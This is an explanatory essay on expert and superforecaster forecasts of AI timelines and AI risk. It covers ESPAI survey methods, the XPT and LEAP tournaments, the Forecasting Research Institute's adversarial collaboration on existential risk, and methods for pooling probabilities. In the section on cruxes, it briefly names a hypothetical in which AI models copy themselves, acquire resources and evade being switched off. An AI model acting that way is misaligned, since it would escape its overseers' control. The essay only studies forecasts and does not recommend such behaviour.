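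One plausible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format makes it hard to express doubt that an event will ever happen. A person who suspects that machines will never do every job must still enter a number of years for a 90% chance, so the huge numbers in the data may be attempts to say "never". In the fixed-years format, the same person can write 0%, and at least 15% of respondents did so for FAOL even at 50 years. The years listed in the question may also influence answers, because a respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 may take them as a hint about the range that sensible people are considering.

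Neither explanation shows which format brings out people's real beliefs, if they have settled ones. AI Impacts therefore fits curves to both sets of answers and averages all the curves. Its 2047 date for HLMI is thus a compromise between the half of the sample whose median answers point to 2043 and the half whose answers point to 2063.

### How much the curves and averages matter

AI Impacts has never explained why it chose the gamma family. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that it fits most respondents acceptably but more than 15% extremely badly. When it can't fit all three points, it tends to fit two and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of roughly 7,000 to 1.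 The squared-gap rule allows this because it counts the gap between 90% and 99.98% as no worse than the gap between 50% and 60%.

He refitted the data with a logarithmic penalty, which punishes such errors much more, and then with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The individual curves improved, but their average hardly changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but most of the fits were acceptable and probably outweigh the bad ones. The choice of curve therefore seems a poor reason to distrust the published dates.

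The choice of average has a much larger effect. In the example with three respondents, the mean and the median both reach 50% after about 20 years, but the mean takes 50 years to reach 80% and the median only 38. Adamczewski found the same pattern in every question he examined. The median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, which makes its curve steeper and gives an impression of greater confidence.

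For full automation of labor (FAOL), the difference is large because opinion is polarized. For a year such as 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of respondents has implied probabilities near zero and another has them near 100%, so an average of 50% describes almost nobody's view. Adamczewski's rerun of the FAOL data, which uses the mean as AI Impacts does, gives a 20% chance by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843. The last date is so late because a minority think full automation is centuries away or will never happen, and as long as they make up more than about a fifth of the sample, the mean can't reach 80%.

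Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some researchers recommend because it gives more weight to extreme probabilities. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and that of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so a tenfold difference in one person's forecast barely changes the result. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. But it breaks down in ESPAI, where many people answer exactly 0% or 100%, because a single 0% can make the whole result zero. By trying different cut-offs for extreme answers, he estimated that the ordinary mean has about the same effect as treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%, which is a strange way to treat answers to a survey that explicitly asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

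His own summary uses the median and gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers, and the result depends on the decision to weight the two questions equally, so 2073 should not be treated as a correction of 2047. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He favors pooling because he expects readers to remember only one number, and to pick the one they like if AI Impacts publishes two. He adds that AI Impacts already pools the two formats, which also disagree. That is a fair point about consistency, but the two formats describe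 the same event, and a date that mixes HLMI and FAOL does not forecast either one.

His firmest recommendation, to show how much the respondents disagree, is well supported. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The shaded band in AI Impacts' charts is far narrower because it shows the uncertainty in the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

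### Human-level AI in other exercises

Other exercises ask about events that sound similar to HLMI, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people in all areas.

| Exercise and date of answers | Who answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | AI researchers and theorists | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 |
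| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Authors at AI conferences | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Authors at AI conferences | FAOL | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Experts | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

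The LEAP dates need to be converted before they can be compared with the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then gave a date on the assumption that this happens. The experts put the first probability at 80%, and their conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Their overall probability for 2050 is therefore 40%, which is half of 80%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the two conditional forecasts puts that at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than 2050. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

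LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a different standard, under which the system must exceed top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, with no stated limit on cost. The forecast date applies to the first definition, so a reader who quotes it with the footnote's definition misreports the forecast.

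Definitions account for the largest gap in the table, the 56 years between HLMI and FAOL, which came from the same respondents in the same survey year. They probably also help explain why the first ESPAI gave a much later date than Müller and Bostrom got a few years earlier, 2061 against 2040. Müller and Bostrom asked about doing "most" professions as well as a "typical" person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, as HLMI requires. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* makes this point about earlier surveys in general and says that, other things being equal, they should produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom also asked only for years, the format that gave earlier dates in ESPAI. Even specialists confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to ESPAI's HLMI result, which makes the 2047 date look like a forecast of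 something much easier.

When people answer matters nearly as much as the format. With the same question and much the same kind of respondent, ESPAI's HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and 12 of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The closeness of 2040 and 2042 in the table is therefore a coincidence. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, surveyed in 2012 and 2013, gave 2040 for the easier event. ESPAI's respondents did not give a date as early as 2042 for the harder event until 2024.

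Groups that answered the same question at the same time differ less. LEAP's experts and superforecasters are three years apart. Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed by at most ten years. The general-intelligence researchers gave the earliest dates, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) suggests that people in that field may be predisposed to expect general intelligence soon.

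Who answered may matter more in the comparison between LEAP's experts and ESPAI's authors. LEAP leaves out physical work, accepts 90% of tasks instead of all of them, and allows the machines to cost five times as much as people. These terms should make its AGI easier to reach than HLMI, and LEAP's panel answered 16 months later, after more progress. Yet its overall 50% year is some 15 years after ESPAI's. LEAP's other requirements could explain part of the gap. The system must be a product on the market, it is compared with a very good professional, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Economists and policy specialists, who make up much of LEAP's panel, may also expect slower progress than authors at machine-learning conferences. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributes without asking both groups the same question.

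The same difficulty affects the most striking change among superforecasters. In the XPT, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters gave what amounts to a 40% chance that most panelists would agree by 2047. Some of the increase surely reflects developments in AI between the two surveys. But the XPT question required Bostrom to be alive, satisfied by his own definition of AGI and willing to say so, while LEAP specified a standard and had panelists vote on whether it had been met. The two groups of superforecasters were also not identical.

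## What happens when forecasters argue with each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the institute designed the XPT partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts. People who answer a survey, by contrast, never have to defend their forecasts to anyone who disagrees. The organisers asked 172 questions, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and energy.

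### The tournament's four stages

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts privately, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI combined the two groups so that each had to deal with the other's arguments. Everyone made final forecasts in the fourth stage. This order allows participants' initial views to be compared with their views after talking to their peers and, later, to the other group.

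In 2022, FRI could not yet reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so for the long-range questions it experimented with bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It hoped these two abilities would be early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

### How likely the two groups thought an AI catastrophe was

The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median probabilities by 2100:

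| Group and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, from AI | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, from AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| All experts, from any cause | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, from any cause | 9% | 1% |

The AI experts thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave 6% and 1% as the estimates for AI in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, but those are the estimates for extinction from any cause.

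Months of debate did little to resolve the disagreement about whether AI would kill everyone by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and even though there was money on offer for persuading others. The two sides disagreed much less about the near future. A reader of the announcement quotes the paper's finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI.

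The exact percentages are not very reliable. When FRI surveyed the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of a percentage made the estimates about a million times lower. The effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but one reader pointed out that even a thousandfold drop among superforecasters would greatly change the results, and that the experts needed to be tested for the effect too. Karger also concedes that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. The gap between the groups' estimates is somewhat more reliable than either estimate, since both groups answered in the same format, though the format may have affected one group more than the other.

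### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and much more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show that they can state each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

FRI recruited eleven "sceptics" from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. For the eleven "concerned" participants, FRI wanted people who would put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist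 researchers who knew the subject. Several of them also had good public records on short-range forecasts.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the XPT's definition of catastrophe and slightly broader than extinction.

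FRI paid participants by the hour and let them choose their hours, suggesting 3 to 10 a week for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, partly because only the sceptics had preparatory reading. This included a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Most sceptics also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone argued on an online forum and had a call with a member of the other group every two weeks. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's position before the two looked for questions that might settle their differences.

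| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, at the start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Debate explains little of even the small movement in the table. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, politicians had begun to discuss regulation, and leading figures in the field had signed a public statement on the dangers. Only one cited a better understanding of an argument about base rates, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their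 forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it's hard to say that they moved in either direction as a group.

The gap remains large even when the question includes catastrophes that many people would survive. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The sceptics' estimate was about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe.

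### The search for a question that would move both sides

If the two groups disagreed about AI in 2100 because they expected different things by 2030, then events up to 2030 should narrow their disagreement. FRI and the participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. They came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into 33 questions meant to take about ten minutes each. It also gave participants four questions meant to take an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the existential risk if it happened, and FRI calculated how much they should expect to learn from the answer.

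The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some version of the question was the best one available for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

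For the pair in the middle of the ranking, to whom FRI gave the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, the answer would have these effects:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought a positive finding was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. Using a compromise of about 22%, FRI estimated that learning the answer would on average reduce their 22.7-point disagreement by a little over one percentage point, or about 5%. A positive finding would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Their disagreement shrinks on average because testers are more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael a little less worried.

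Blake is not typical of the sceptics here. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if testers found these abilities. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so this tenfold rise has little effect when averaged over the possible test results. Karger found it fascinating that both sides recognised the same warning sign but differed so much over whether it would appear.

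Other questions mattered to only one side. The most informative one for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said it would make no difference to them. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. So each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more because participants trust certain people to notice important new information than because they follow the crowd, but the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

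Some popular topics of public debate were useless for this purpose. The median member of each group would not change their estimate on learning whether American growth had averaged 4% a year, or whether the US government had required testing of AI systems before release. FRI also asked about world output growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as proof that people could control very powerful AI, and others as proof that dangerous AI was on its way.

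The figure of one percentage point is a weaker result than it sounds. FRI didn't ask how people would respond if several of the events happened together, so nobody knows how much all the evidence available by 2030 would change their forecasts. The sample was small, and participants spent ten minutes on most of the questions. Mathematics also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because that possibility alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. A better question might exist, and FRI invited readers to find one. But the result counts against the hope that the two sides disagree mainly about some event that everyone will be able to check by 2030.

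### More agreement about the next thousand years

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a severe fall in well-being. The two groups' totals were close there too.

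| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is the median of separate answers, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.)

Rodriguez took this to mean that both sides see a real danger and differ mainly about its urgency, which would support many of the same precautions. That is partly right, since several sceptics said they considered even a 1% risk far too high. But the two groups fear different things, even though their totals are similar. Adding up the medians for the various ways AI could cause extinction by 2100 gives about 15% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the sceptics. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that extinction makes up a large part of what the concerned group fears this century and almost none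 of what the sceptics fear. A forecast for the year 3023 is also even harder to check than one for 2100, so agreement on it means little.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Readers of the XPT first blamed low engagement for how little the participants persuaded each other. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant said in the Forecasting Research Institute discussion that he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and that he had wanted calls throughout the tournament.

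The 2023 project fixed most of these problems and produced nearly the same result. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and would require many things to go wrong. The sceptics knew that their opponents saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and feared that competition would make companies careless. Karger sees no evidence that people who had spent 50 to 100 hours on the question would have agreed after 1,000, though nobody has tried it. People can also list an argument without fully appreciating it, and some participants still thought that the other side had misunderstood them. Low engagement may have contributed to the XPT's result, but it does not convincingly explain a gap that remained after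 this much effort.

Weak incentives are harder to rule out as an explanation. In an ordinary tournament, forecasters who ignore a good argument soon get worse scores, but those who are wrong about 2100 face no such penalty. The XPT rewarded people for persuading others and for predicting what others would say, and the 2023 project paid by the hour, so neither directly rewarded anyone for giving up a mistaken belief about the distant future. Changing sides might also hurt a person's standing among colleagues. The greater agreement on short-range questions fits this explanation, but it would also appear if people simply had different ideas about what happens after 2030. FRI would need to vary the incentives to distinguish between these explanations, which it did not do in either project.

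Selection certainly affected the 2023 result. FRI chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly. It drew the sceptics from people who had already spent months in the XPT and ended with low estimates, so they were among the people least likely to change their minds on hearing similar arguments again. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety and had presumably considered the standard objections long before. The result from such a group doesn't show that debate never changes minds about AI. But the XPT didn't select its participants this way, and their views didn't converge either. Selection can explain why the 2023 gap was so wide, at 20% against 0.12%, better than it can explain why the XPT's smaller gap persisted.

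At a deeper level, the two sides disagree because they start with different ideas of how fast societies change. The sceptics expect capable AI to spread slowly, as most inventions have. Machines may do well on almost every task and still need people for the few that remain difficult, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots lag behind software, firms take years to reorganise, and governments respond to early accidents. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned participants compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and point out that humans drove many large mammals to extinction on most continents. If that comparison is right, the usual pace of commerce and regulation offers little reassurance.

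The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, so the 405-year gap depends on what they think happens afterwards, and not just on whether they think machines will become clever. Some participants, though, may also have had very different machines in mind when they agreed that AI would be "powerful".

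The groups also disagree about which kind of reasoning to trust. Sceptics start from base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before, and note that humanity has never gone extinct and that predictions of doom have a poor record. A long argument about future AI may look sound at each step, but if it needs six steps and each is 70% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only about 12% likely. The concerned group replies that base rates help little with something unprecedented, because the answer depends on which past events one compares it with. Yael also applied the argument about multiple steps to survival, saying that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it too might require many things to go right, such as solving alignment, restraining competition and catching mistakes in time.

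The answers on individual cruxes support this account quite well. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median would not change. A practical demonstration, such as the finding about self-copying models, would raise the sceptics' median tenfold. Part of the difference may be about trust, because the question specified that experts chosen by the concerned side would judge the solution. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's two groups had similar short-range accuracy, which gives neither a reason to defer to the other.

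Karger concludes that low engagement and different short-term expectations did not explain the gap, and that significant evidence supports two other explanations, different long-term expectations and different broader worldviews. The XPT gives some independent support for the worldview explanation. People who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, as they would if forecasters disagreed about how fragile the world is. But the same pattern could arise if some people habitually write down 3% for anything frightening and others write down 0.03%. "Worldview" can also be a label for any disagreement that the other explanations don't account for. FRI has good evidence that the groups reason differently, but less evidence about why.

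Personality is one possible cause that neither project measured. In their summary of the 2023 study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more readily, which suggests they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. A future project could check both ideas cheaply with personality tests.

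### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method, a way of organising expert disagreement, in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, read a coordinator's summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for a few rounds. They never argue face to face, so a famous or forceful member has less influence over the rest. The XPT also began with private forecasts, but its participants then argued directly and in teams. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn, a risk that Delphi largely avoids.

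Forecasts in a Delphi panel usually end up closer together than they began, partly because participants learn and partly because they move towards the median they have just been shown, whether or not it is right. If FRI had put its 22 participants through a few anonymous rounds, their forecasts might well have ended closer together than 20% and 0.12%, but convergence alone would not have made either side's forecast more accurate.

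## How answers are combined, compared and tracked over time

Half of FRI's 22 participants in 2023 ended up around 20% and the other half around 0.12%. No single number describes such a divided panel well, but organisers usually publish one, and the method they use to combine the answers can change it by a factor of several.

### Four ways to combine probabilities

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17.6% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds gives a figure between them. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

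combined odds = (0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0835

Converting back, 0.0835/1.0835 is about 7.7%. The methods also respond differently when one person changes their answer.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.6% | 5% | 7.7% |
| The lowest falls to 0.01% | 17.4% | 5% | 3.2% |
| The highest rises to 95% | 24.6% | 5% | 12.2% |

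The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. It gives a worried minority a lot of influence, since the person who said 60% contributes 12 of the 17.6 points. The mean also keeps a set of probabilities adding up to 100%, which medians often fail to do. Murphy and colleagues therefore report means when LEAP's experts divide 100% among several scenarios, and medians for most other questions.

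The main argument for the median is that a typing error or one eccentric answer can hardly move it. Murphy and colleagues add that a simple median does well across many settings in the research on combining forecasts. The drawback is that the median would stay at 5% even if the two most worried people had excellent reasons and became certain.

The geometric mean of odds, which Adamczewski considered for ESPAI, suits questions where very small probabilities matter. If everyone learns the same fact and multiplies their odds by the same factor, the combined odds also change by that factor. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% need special treatment, as they did in ESPAI.

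Extremizing pushes a combined figure away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the 7.7% in the example becomes 2.4%. The argument is that people who each hold part of the evidence are too cautious as a group. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that justifies 70%. All the averages above give 70%. Someone who knew all five clues would multiply the five odds of 7 to 3, get about 69 to 1, and say 98.6%. If the five had all read the same article, 70% would be right without extremizing.

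The Good Judgment Project extremized its forecasts of world politics, but the case for doing so with long-range AI forecasts is weaker. Panellists read many of the same papers and news reports, so their evidence overlaps. The method also assumes that people with no evidence would say 50%. Suppose two people start from a base rate of 2%, and separate clues raise each person's forecast to 10%. Together the clues justify about 38%, but extremizing would push their average of 10% towards zero. Many people who forecast catastrophes start from a low base rate, so extremizing could move their combined forecast in the wrong direction.

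Whichever method organisers choose, one number can't show how far apart the answers were. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. They differed even more about medicine. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

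### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

A panel's forecasts can cover a wide range because its members disagree or because each of them is unsure. LEAP collects quantiles, so FRI can measure both. When FRI asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert said 18%. The middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%, which measures disagreement. The typical expert gave a 25% chance of a figure below 9% and a 25% chance of one above 28%, which measures individual uncertainty.

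To combine disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability curve to each expert's quantiles and average the curves. The pooled distribution is the spread of outcomes one would get by repeatedly picking an expert at random and drawing an outcome from that expert's curve. For working hours, the middle half of this distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, wider than either of the other ranges because it includes both kinds of variation.

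The law of total variance then splits the spread exactly:

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's means

Suppose one person expects 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variances are 25 and 100, which average 62.5. Each mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 15%, so the variance of the means is 25. The total variance is 87.5, of which 71% comes from individual uncertainty and 29% from disagreement.

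Across the LEAP questions that allowed ranges, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. For working hours, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution rose from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share due to uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. So experts were less sure about 2030, and their disagreement grew faster than their uncertainty.

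These percentages depend on the fitted curves. LEAP forecasters usually give only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the shape of the curve determines how much probability lies far from the middle. Variance is very sensitive to those distant values. Some of the measured disagreement may also be noise, since a person who hadn't thought much about working hours might give a different answer on another day.

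The pooled distribution describes the panel's opinions and may not be the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging the curves of well-calibrated forecasters produces a badly calibrated result. The average tends to be too wide because it adds the forecasters' disagreement to uncertainty that each of them had already stated correctly. Taking the median of each quantile separately avoids this, but it hides most of the disagreement.

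### How groups compare in LEAP

LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. FRI ran 408 pairwise tests between the four fields, and 32 were significant at the 5% level. If the fields held the same views, about 20 would be significant by chance. The excess of about a dozen is hard to interpret because the same people answered many related questions, so the tests are not independent.

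The four fields may still differ in their views. Each has only about 70 to 120 members, who disagree a great deal among themselves, and a test on samples of that size can miss a moderate difference. But the similarity between the fields' answers helps explain why LEAP's headline results hardly change when FRI gives each field equal weight.

The public differed more clearly from the experts, predicting less progress in 71% of cases. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, while the median member of the public expected 50%. For the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030, the medians were 18% and 10%. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least as important as a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press, and the public gave 22%.

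Forecasts by individual experts and members of the public still overlap heavily. Murphy and colleagues report that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert gives the faster forecast about 58% of the time. To test whether carelessness explained the public's lower forecasts, FRI compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and found that neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

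Superforecasters' forecasts were much closer to the experts', and where the two groups differed, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress. The gap is much smaller than the one over extinction in the XPT, but LEAP's early questions were mostly about capabilities and adoption up to 2040, and the XPT's groups had also agreed more about the near future.

### How the same people changed their forecasts

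In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, FRI asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels. FRI asked the question again in April and May 2026, the first time it had repeated any LEAP question.

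The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's expected level by multiplying each level by the probability the person gave it and adding up the results. It then compared the averages for people who had answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
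| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the public fell further behind both. Changes in the panel's membership can't explain these shifts, though the forecasts of people who had left by 2026 might have changed differently.

Some participants changed their forecasts by more than the averages suggest, in both directions. While 74% stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Some of these changes may have come from people who couldn't remember their first answer and divided the 100% differently the second time.

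The shift looks larger when summarized by each person's most likely level. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century. These figures exaggerate small changes of mind, because a person's most likely level can change when the probabilities of two levels move from 34% and 33% to 33% and 34%. The expected level is also imperfect, because it treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture.

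### A study of AI and the American economy

A person who forecasts modest economic growth may think that AI will improve slowly, or that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. Their growth forecast alone doesn't show which view they hold. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate these views by asking for growth forecasts under several assumptions about AI. The study is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago issued another version.

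The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed it. After the organisers excluded those who didn't meet the study's criteria, 69 economists and 52 AI specialists remained. Of the AI specialists, 27 worked in industry and 25 in policy. The study also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, with extra prizes for good explanations.

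The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those on the invitation lists. Only two came from the separate list of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, and only 35% were from North America, although the questions concerned the US economy. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which made little difference to most results.

Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

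- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It does almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
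- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, writes books that could have won a Pulitzer Prize in 2025, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, but leave open how many firms and households would use it. Because progress might be uneven, participants gave each scenario a probability of being the best overall match. They then forecast economic outcomes, both conditional on each scenario and overall. If someone's answers were inconsistent, for example because their overall forecast didn't fit their conditional ones, the organisers invited them to revise their answers.

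On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave more to slow progress (45.0%) and slightly less to rapid progress (12.6%). The public gave rapid progress 18.1%, the highest of any group.

### Growth, work and wealth under each scenario

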